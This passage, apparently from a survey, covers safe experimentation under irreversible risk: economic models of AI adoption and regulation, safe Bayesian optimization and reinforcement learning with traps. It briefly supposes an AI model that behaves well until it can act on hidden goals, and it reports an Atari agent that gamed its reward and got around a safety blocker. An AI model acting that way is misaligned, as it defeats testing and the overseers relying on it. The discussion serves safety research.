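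Retreating to a lower level can also change how long harm takes to appear. In Liski and Salanié's model, a pending catastrophe is equally likely to appear at a low level and at a high one, so the experimenter learns just as much while waiting at the low level. They contrast this with older models in which a lower level postpones the catastrophe. If a lower level does postpone it, retreating gives more protection but less information. In the extreme case, where harm can appear only at the high level, the legacy doesn't change during the retreat.

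The calculation fails most seriously when the thing under test can influence when the harm appears. An employee who plans to steal may wait until the probation period is over. An AI model with goals its developers did not intend might likewise behave well until it has an opportunity to act on them. If every dangerous system would behave well throughout the wait, the legacy stays at 10% however long the experimenter waits. If half of them would, and the rest reveal themselves after a mean delay of one year, the legacy falls towards 5.3% as the wait gets longer. To get below that, the experimenter needs a test that can expose the danger before the system acts.

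## Models of learning about harm through use, and of rivals who experiment

In the models so far, waiting reveals only the harm that earlier steps have already set off. People can learn about a technology's dangers in other ways, such as by testing it in a laboratory or seeing how others misuse it. An experimenter has a reason to wait for this evidence if it will arrive whether or not people use the technology, but learns nothing by waiting if it arrives only through use. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the evidence depends on use.

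### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which a disaster would reveal at a random date. If that happens, sectors that have switched try to go back, but some can't. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models after finding that they harm learning. A sector that can't go back keeps doing damage, which grows with the technology's productivity.

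The disaster is equally likely whether few or many sectors use the technology, so society learns just by letting time pass. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. A planner should let a sector switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with the technology, starting with the sectors that would do the least damage.

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, a pattern that Acemoglu and Lensman call "typically convex". The expected loss is proportional to the chance of a disaster, so halving that chance roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept in the next sector. In an appendix to their working paper, they show that learning has the opposite effect if sectors differ in how much they gain rather than in how much damage they do.

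The working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) gives a numerical example. The chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage in those sectors would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4%. The table applies the paper's formula to its two growth rates for the new technology.

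| Year, if no disaster has happened | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one, but then proceeds more slowly. If a sector gets stuck, its future damage grows along with the technology. At 2.6% growth, the discounted total is about 71 times the current year's net damage, and at 3.8% it is 500 times. Delay also forgoes relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

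The figure of 500 is so high because 3.8% is just below the 4% discount rate, and the sixty-year wait is due in large part to that choice. The result also depends on damage large enough that every sector would go back if it could.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they pay for only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a firm whose sector does damage of 4 pays for only 2. By the same formula, firms would then complete the switch to the slower technology in about 30 years, whereas the planner would take 43. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some such rule is always better than no regulation if sectors differ only in the damage they do and firms never pay for all of it.

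### Learning that comes only with use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Full use therefore guarantees that the planner knows by the second period whether the technology is harmful.

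Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and both periods count equally. In cases where learning comes with time, suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful technology. The table shows how much use is best in the first period.

| | 30% chance that it is harmful | 35% chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Full use | None |
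| Learning with time, reversible | Full use | None |
| Learning with time, irreversible | None | None |
| Learning with use, reversible | Full use | Full use |
| Learning with use, irreversible | 58% | 46% |

If the technology has a 35% chance of being harmful, a planner who can't learn anything should reject it, because full use has an expected loss of 0.05 per period. If use is both informative and reversible, the planner should accept that loss in the first period. The technology has a 65% chance of proving harmless and bringing a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the plan has an expected value of 0.60. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

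When use is irreversible, the chance to learn from it makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. At a 30% chance of harm, the planner cuts use from 100% to 58% to limit the damage if use proves harmful. At 35%, the planner raises use from zero to 46% because the information is worth some risk. Partial use is best only in these irreversible cases. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) expects some of AI's effects to be hard to reverse and accordingly recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

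Both papers consider a technology that may be harmful and assume that a period without bad news is reassuring. They differ on whether bad news can arrive only if people are using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose to have learning depend on time rather than use "mostly for simplicity", and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

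Gans suggests a way to tell which assumption fits a given harm. Laboratory tests work well when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once millions use it.

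A single technology can therefore call for both approaches. Use adds risk and isn't needed for evidence when a laboratory can detect the harm, but a long delay leaves society as ignorant as before when only wide use can reveal it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, extends the second point to a choice between two competing technologies. If everyone uses one of them, society learns whether it is harmful but nothing about the other, which may only seem safer.

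### Approval with later withdrawal

Regulators of drugs and aircraft use both kinds of learning, since they require tests before approval and can withdraw a product afterwards. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, treat this as a stopping rule with three cutoffs. The regulator tracks the probability that a product is good:

- If the probability falls below a rejection cutoff during testing, testing ends and the product never reaches the market.
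- If it rises above an approval cutoff, the product goes on sale.
- If it later falls below a withdrawal cutoff, the regulator takes the product off the market.

The withdrawal cutoff lies between the other two. It is below the break-even point because the regulator can still learn from keeping the product on sale. If a good product provides 1 unit of benefit a year and a bad one does 3 units of harm, the product breaks even when the probability that it is good is 75%. A regulator should tolerate a somewhat lower probability for a while, in case later evidence is better.

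A regulator has to enforce the rule, because an unregulated firm in this model would start selling at once and never stop. The firm also pays for the tests, so cutoffs that are too strict may discourage it from testing a valuable product at all. Henry and colleagues find that when a good product brings large benefits to people other than the firm, the regulator should be more lenient and should not hold the firm liable for harm. When those outside benefits are small, liability helps discourage excessive experimentation.

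In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar procedure for AI. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox test, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

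All of this requires evidence that the regulator can trust. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models firms that know how a new technology will turn out and a regulator that must rely on their advice. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so they recommend it whenever they would profit, even if it harms society. An established firm has something to lose, which makes its advice more credible, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market. With ten equally capable firms, that happens at most one time in ten, so a regulator who mainly wants to avoid harm will rarely approve anything.

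Callander and Li intend this for technologies that are hard to reverse and that nobody can try out on a small scale. The resulting error is too much caution. But if the firms don't know where the danger lies, the regulator can't learn it from them, even when their advice is honest.

### Rivals who share the risk

In the models so far, one decision-maker sets the size of each step. Diekert also studies several parties who share a resource with an unknown threshold, such as farmers drawing on the same groundwater. Each gets an equal share of the amount already known to be safe, and can take more at the risk of ruining the supply for everyone.

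A party that takes a bolder step keeps all of the immediate gain but bears only part of the risk. However, if the step succeeds, everyone can use the larger safe amount from then on, so that party gets only part of the later benefit, which weakens its incentive to experiment. Either effect can be stronger in principle, but Diekert finds that in most cases the parties experiment too much.

The earlier square-root example, again starting from 0, shows how much difference this can make.

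| Number of parties | Level they reach in one step | Chance of crossing the threshold | Lowest safe level at which they would all stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35% | 34 |
| 5 | 42 | 42% | 39 |
| 10 | 51 | 51% | 43 |
| 20 | 68 | 68% | 51 |
| 38 | 100 | 100% | 60 |

The last column shows the exception, in which ten parties who inherit a safe level of 45 can all stay there, exactly as a single owner would, without a contract or enforcement. Each would lose its share of 45 if the supply collapsed, which outweighs the private gain from taking a little more. A more valuable safe level makes restraint easier because each party has more to lose and less to gain from another unit. Twenty parties at 45 would still push further because each one's share is smaller.

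Restraint also depends on what the parties expect of one another. If a party thinks the others are about to take everything, it gains nothing by holding back, so a rush to exhaust the resource is always another possible outcome. Diekert calculates that in a ten-party example, caution can still be the better choice for a party that thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will rush. He also cites a laboratory experiment on a similar game, whose participants failed to coordinate on the cautious outcome. It is unclear whether they could talk to each other, which has helped participants coordinate in other experiments.

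When overshooting does extra damage, rivalry can also remove the advantage of small steps. In that version of Diekert's model, two rivals take one larger step where a single owner would take several, because neither rival considers the extra damage that overshooting does to the other. The exception is when the rivals are extremely patient.

Rivals sometimes experiment too little rather than too boldly. Diekert contrasts his game with models in which experiments are reversible and everyone can see the results. In those models, each party would rather learn from the others' experiments than run its own, so learning is often too slow.

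### When the loss is total

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner limits the damage by limiting how many sectors can get stuck. That works only if each sector's use endangers mainly that sector, because restricting use to a few sectors would not cap the loss if one user could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their way of weighing damage against output may not hold for existential risk, and Gans distinguishes the harms he models from the catastrophic ones people fear from more general AI.

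In Gans's reversible case, the planner can stop using a harmful technology but can't undo the damage from the first period. If that damage is 1,000 instead of 3, the planner should accept at most a 0.1% chance of harm without learning. Learning raises this limit only to about 0.2%, because the information is worth at most one more period of benefit. A longer future would raise the limit, but a total loss would destroy that future too.

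Withdrawal has the same weakness. Henry and colleagues assume that it ends the harm and leaves society with a payoff of zero, but it can't help if irreversible harm comes before the warning. Only the tests before approval can then protect society. Liability also becomes ineffective if nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

Diekert sets the value of the resource after a collapse to zero, so the most the parties can lose is what they get from it. If a collapse harmed each of them more than that, they would be willing to stop at a lower level of use, though a party that expected the others to cross the threshold anyway would still have no reason to hold back. The parties ignore harm to outsiders, such as the public when AI companies compete, however large it is.

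## Safe Bayesian optimization: algorithms that step only where safety can be inferred

In most of the economic models, an experimenter who survives a step learns only that the step was safe. Engineers can often also measure how close the step came to causing harm. For example, a thermometer in a chemical reactor shows how many degrees remain before the critical temperature, which helps predict whether the next setting will be safe. Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of algorithms that use such readings to find the best setting of a machine or a medical treatment without trying a dangerous one.

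Each setting x has an unknown true value f(x), and a test returns that value plus some measurement error. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least h, a threshold the user chooses. Every setting tested must be safe, not just the one finally recommended. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts this requirement with looser versions of the task, which allow failures during the search or cap their number. Only the strict version is suitable when a failure could cause irreversible harm. It also assumes that each test starts afresh, unlike learning over sequences of actions, where one action changes what is possible next.

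### How far a step can go

Suppose the reactor is running 6 degrees below its critical temperature, and the engineer knows that each extra unit of fuel heats it by at most 2 degrees. The engineer can then add 3 units without crossing the limit. In general,

safe distance = margin / maximum rate of change.

Mathematicians call an upper bound on this rate a Lipschitz constant, written L. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to 1 degree, the engineer should first subtract that degree from the margin, which reduces the safe distance to 2.5 units.

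The rule shortens the steps as the limit gets closer. If each unit of fuel really adds only 1 degree, the first step of 3 units leaves a margin of 3 degrees. That allows a second step of 1.5 units, then one of 0.75, and so on. The total approaches 6 units, where the limit lies, but never passes it. Splitting an advance into smaller steps gained nothing under affirmative learning, but it helps here because each reading shows how much margin is left.

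All of this depends on the assumed rate. If each unit of fuel really adds 4 degrees, the limit is 1.5 units away, and a step of 3 takes the reactor 6 degrees past it. An engineer who tried a single unit first would see the margin fall from 6 degrees to 2 and realise that the assumed rate was wrong. This precaution works if the temperature rises steadily, but not if it rises slowly at first and then sharply.

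### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. In the original version, a single function measures both how good a setting is and how safe it is. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. The user supplies at least one setting already known to be safe.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the readings so far. This is a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untested ones. A confidence band extends some number of standard deviations above and below the estimate.
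3. The algorithm works out the safe set, meaning all the settings it can infer to be safe. It applies the margin rule around each setting already in the set, using the bottom of the band as the value there.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the set. A setting might be the best if the top of its band is at least as high as the bottom of every other band. It might enlarge the set if a true value at the top of its band would make some new setting safe.
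5. It tests whichever of these candidates has the widest band, then returns to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the maximum rate of change is 2, and the only setting known to be safe is 10, where the band runs from 6 to 8. The bottom of the band gives a safe distance of 3, so the safe set runs from 7 to 13. If the true value at 10 were 8, the safe distance would be 4, so testing 10 again might enlarge the set. If SafeOpt instead tests 13 and the band there narrows to between 3 and 5, the upper end of the safe set moves to 14.5.

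*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) points out that the widest confidence bands are usually at the edge of the safe set. This makes the search efficient, but SafeOpt often goes about as far as its assumptions allow, which leaves little safety margin if they are wrong.

The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists eight later algorithms that are based on SafeOpt and generally share its structure. One of them, StageOpt, finishes enlarging the safe set before it starts looking for the best setting.

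### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, such as 99%, SafeOpt will never test an unsafe setting. With the same probability, it will find a setting whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best it can safely reach. They also give an upper bound on the number of tests this takes. Halving the tolerance raises that bound at least fourfold.

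The best setting SafeOpt can reach may not be the best overall. If a much better setting lies beyond a wide range of dangerous ones, SafeOpt can't reach it without testing dangerous settings or jumping further than the margin rule allows.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The starting settings really are safe.
- The user knows an upper bound on how fast f can change.
- The measurement errors are bounded and average out to zero.
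- The user knows an upper bound on the norm of f, a number that is larger for functions with bigger or sharper swings. It is defined relative to the Gaussian process's kernel, a formula for how closely the values of nearby settings should agree.

The norm bound helps to determine how wide the confidence band must be. In the original formula, the half-width of the band after t tests is √β standard deviations, where

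β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ).

Here B is the bound on the squared norm, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ measures how much t tests can reveal about f. With a 1% chance of failure, 20 tests and a γ of only 1, the band extends more than 360 standard deviations either way. The algorithm would rarely be able to infer from a band that wide that anything new was safe.

### Why the guarantee often fails in practice

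Users have mostly replaced the formula with a fixed number of standard deviations, typically two or three. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a shortcut of this kind, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 sets of noisy readings for each. A band of two standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in about 27% of cases.

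They also tried a more recent formula that gives a much narrower band while keeping the guarantee. The number of standard deviations the band extends on each side is the norm plus a term for measurement error. Guessing a norm of 2.5 when it is really 10 therefore makes the band 7.5 standard deviations too narrow on each side.

The table shows results for several versions of the search, run 10,000 times on each function with 20 tests per run. The last column shows how far the final recommendation got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

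| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

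In the versions that used a norm, the accepted chance of failure was 1%. The theorem applies that limit to every function that fits its assumptions, not just to the average across functions. With the norm guessed at 2.5, the average was 0.9%, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. A real user has only one function and doesn't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

Overestimating the norm is safe but can make the algorithm useless. With the norm set at twice its true value, more than two-thirds of the runs never got started. The unsafe versions also found better settings than the version with the true norm, so a user who has been lucky so far may see no reason to change.

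The user can't find the right width for the band by trial and error when each error is the harm they are trying to avoid. The alternative is to derive the norm from what is already known about the system, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical literature and found no practical way to do this. An engineer may know how fast a reactor heats up, for example, but can't calculate the norm from that.

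### Attempts at repair

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It works out the safe set from the margin rule alone, using the latest reading y, a bound E on the measurement error and the maximum rate L. A new setting at distance d from the one just tested is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at the tested setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d between that setting and the new one. If both bounds are correct, safety is certain, not just highly probable. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor model slows the search but doesn't make it dangerous. However, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

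LoSBO stayed safe throughout these simulations largely because it had information that no real user would have. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the maximum rate of change from the true function and added 10%. Estimating it from tests would be circular, because those tests would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also suggests simulation, but warns that finding a bound is not trivial. Even so, an engineer is more likely to notice a mistake in a rate of heating than in an abstract norm.

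Another approach is to estimate the norm from the readings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the readings so far and choose a norm near the top of the range of those functions' norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function whose norm was 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe settings when the norm was guessed at 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when it was guessed at 25. The new method found the best setting in time without testing any unsafe ones.

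Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small regions, because they expect the sharpest changes to lie in unsafe territory. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from balance by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the system settles down, but with 1.0001 the distance grows exponentially. Readings taken only on the safe side may therefore give little idea of how steep the function becomes just beyond it. The method's guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as those of the random functions, which they acknowledge is a form of prior knowledge. In effect, the user must guess what kind of function is likely instead of guessing the norm.

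Measurement errors can also break the guarantee. Most of these algorithms assume that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors follow the same pattern at every setting, which is often false for radar or network delays. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) removes both restrictions, but its method assumes a known norm and was tested only in simulation.

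In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do not use a norm. They generate random functions that fit the readings and draw the band around all of them. This method can handle functions with sudden jumps if the user includes such functions among those generated. They leave the case where the user's model is wrong to future work.

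Their guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's, because it covers each test separately instead of the whole run. In their experiments, they allowed a 10% chance of a violation per test. If 20 tests each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 88%. The actual risk may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't show that.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) presents an algorithm that aims to keep the rate of safety violations below a chosen level and returns to the standard treatment when an alternative looks too risky. This rule may be sensible for a treatment whose failures cause brief discomfort, but it can't justify risking a catastrophe, because a single violation is enough to cause one.

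### Tests on real machines

Researchers have tested two of these methods on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep balanced upright. Each experiment began with a controller that already worked, and the algorithm adjusted two of its settings.

| Experiment | Tests | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tokmak and colleagues (2025), norm estimated from readings | 30 | 0 |
| Tokmak and colleagues (2026), no norm | 20 | 0 |

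In the 2026 experiment, a test was safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its starting position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. The controller improved considerably, and the rod swayed much less by the end. But 20 tests without a violation can't rule out a substantial risk. If every test carried the same risk, a rate as high as 14% would still produce no violations in 20 tests one time in twenty. For 30 tests, the corresponding rate is about 10%. A pendulum is a good system for testing the method because someone can set it upright again after a failure.

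Engineers have also used SafeOpt and its variants on flying robots, walking robots and electric drives, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. Most applications still use a fixed number of standard deviations. The review says this often invalidates the guarantee, though it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. A 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, cited in the review, reported safety violations caused by wrong settings in the Gaussian process. Many later users have fixed those settings in advance, but according to the review, it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

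In medicine, a successful demonstration of safe Bayesian optimization can still be far from a live trial. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for injured spinal cords, using data from 351 stimulations of injured rats across 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt chose among recorded results, so its choices couldn't hurt an animal. It explored a large part of the safely reachable set, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose unsafe patterns.

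### A safe start, known smoothness and immediate harm

Without a safe starting point, the first test may itself cause harm. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm with no prior information can't certify any state as safe at the outset. Knowing that one setting is safe may not be enough. All the runs in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments began from a safe point, yet many never moved beyond it, even when the algorithm used the true norm. The starting point needs a safety margin large enough to cover both the measurement error and the change from moving to a new setting.

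The user also needs a bound on how sharply safety can change, and that bound must hold even where nobody has tested. Physics may supply one for a reactor, but for AI training it would depend on whether dangerous capabilities grow smoothly with computing power. The 2026 methods still rely on an assumption of this kind, either a known rate of change or a choice of which functions are plausible.

To infer which steps are safe, the algorithm needs a measurement of how close each test came to causing harm. If a test reveals only whether the reactor exploded, the experimenter has no safety margin to divide by the rate and is back to affirmative learning. Some methods can handle such yes-or-no outcomes, but they learn where the danger lies partly from failed experiments.

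The current reading is misleading when effects are delayed. Suppose the reactor is 6 degrees below its limit, but fuel already added will heat it by another 4 degrees over the next hour. An engineer who trusts the current reading will add 3 units when only 1 is safe. Similarly, a stimulation pattern that produces a strong muscle response today could damage tissue over several months, and the algorithm would keep treating that pattern and its neighbours as safe.

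Waiting for the full effect solves this if the system otherwise stays the same. If it changes in the meantime, older readings become less reliable. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts an allowance for such change from the margin. If the reactor could drift by 2 degrees during the wait, a margin of 6 degrees allows a step of 2 units instead of 3. If it could drift by more than 6 degrees, the engineer can't infer that even the current setting will stay safe.

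## Reinforcement learning in environments with traps

The algorithms in the last section treat every test as a fresh start, but in many experiments some actions can't be undone. A robot stuck in a crater, for example, can't try a different route. Computer scientists study such problems as reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more total reward, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know.

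A *trap* is a state from which the agent can't recover. An agent that doesn't know where the traps are may enter one while exploring.

### Why standard guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. A typical theorem shows that the average regret per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The agent can make many serious mistakes early on, because it has plenty of time to make up for them.

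This reasoning fails if the environment contains even one trap. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 per step and a trapped agent earns nothing. An agent that falls into the trap at step 100 loses 900 in a run of 1,000 steps and 999,900 in a run of a million, so its average regret per step rises towards 1 as the run gets longer.

Most theorems exclude traps by assuming the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complained that papers present this assumption as a harmless technicality even though it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, can't repair itself after a crash. Other theorems assume someone regularly resets the agent to its starting state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

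*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show that some assumption is unavoidable. One of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose it chooses the left action with probability p. It ends up in Hell with probability p if Hell is on the left, and 1 − p if Hell is on the right. One of these is at least 50%, so no algorithm, however it explores, can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell. The agent needs outside information, either built in beforehand or supplied by someone who knows which action is safe.

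### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only where it can probably return. Their user chooses a safety level δ, such as 99%, and the agent considers only policies for which

P(the agent can get home when recalled) ≥ δ.

The agent is recalled at a random time, so it must always be able to return home. People learning to fly a model helicopter take a similar precaution when they stay low enough to land safely by switching off the motor.

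To explore safely, an agent needs to know the way back, not just that one exists. In one example, the agent can go to a place that certainly has a route back, but it doesn't know which of two directions to take from there. If the wrong direction is fatal, going to that place carries a 50% risk. Labeling each state safe or dangerous isn't enough either, because an action that is acceptable once may be too risky if repeated.

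Computing every policy that meets the condition is too hard in general. So Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check and still guarantees the safety level, though it may rule out some safe exploration. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their agent explored more than standard methods did. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the return rule with the Gaussian-process methods of the last section. In simulation, a rover that ignored whether it could return soon got stuck.

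The method also needs outside information, in the form of starting probabilities for how the environment might behave. These must link different states, so that the agent can learn about a slope before driving onto it. If the probabilities are wrong, the safety level is wrong too. The guarantee covers only one recall, so the risk builds over repeated outings.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a ban on irreversible actions also rules out good ones. Under such a ban, a surgical robot could never make an incision. The ban can also be too permissive if the model's state leaves something out. A car that hits a pedestrian can still drive back to where it started, so the ban protects the pedestrian only if the state includes the pedestrian's health.

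### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A person can also supply the missing knowledge during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained on the human's decisions, took over from the human.

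| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced that number but never to zero. In Pong, the catastrophes continued because agents forgot the penalty. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it had no recent experience of being penalized, and further training weakened what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. A long safe record was therefore poor evidence that the next step would be safe, because the agent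 was still changing.

The failure in Road Runner came from the agent's search for reward, since it could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the Blocker didn't recognise as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. With a real catastrophe, they would have had no chance to do this.

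They also worked out how much human labour the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed.

For Pong, the human watching time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 is the number of observations per attempt at the forbidden move, and it was low because the untrained agent kept trying that move. Once the agent had learned to avoid the area, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations, so training a Blocker on it would have taken about 110 days of watching. A human must watch a more careful agent for longer to collect enough examples of danger. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

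The human also has to catch every attempt. Someone who misses 1% of attempts has a 70% chance of missing at least one of 120. In these experiments, the agent could still avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. By contrast, a player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looked wrong.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that current robot systems generally rely on a human operator to monitor them, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. It proposes giving those jobs to a second learning agent, with the human as a backstop. That would save labour, but the second agent would have to recognise dangers that it too is still learning about.

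### A budget of violations

Ray and colleagues suggest writing safety as a limit instead of mixing it into the reward. The agent receives a cost of 1 whenever it does something unsafe, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward subject to

expected total cost per episode ≤ d,

where an episode is one complete attempt at the task and d is a budget the user sets. The usual way to enforce the limit is an adaptive penalty, which rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have to guess the right size. If it is too small, the agent learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

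They tested this with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO's results equal 1. PPO, a standard training algorithm, ignored the costs. TRPO is another standard algorithm, and CPO is a version of TRPO designed to respect the limit at every update.

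| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above budget at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Over the whole of training, agents with the adaptive penalty did about a quarter as much harm as agents with no safety rule, though the budget allowed part of that harm. They also gave up most of the reward. Testing only the finished agents would miss the harm done during training and make the penalty look like an almost complete solution. These results are too old to show how today's algorithms perform, but they illustrate why a benchmark should count violations during training. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark built partly on Safety Gym, was designed to compare the major algorithms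 on a common platform.

Like the cap on the violation rate in the last section, a budget fails when a single violation is irreversible, because it limits the average number of violations rather than the chance of a first one. If the budget allows one fatal accident per 1,000 episodes, an agent that uses all of it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 episodes.

Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve this. The adaptive penalty rises in response to violations, so an agent that starts with no knowledge of the danger must cause at least one violation before it can learn from the penalty. The overall cost rate also hides rare disasters. One catastrophe in ten million steps gives an excellent score, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a very long run could average away early harm.

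### Why thorough exploration leads into the trap

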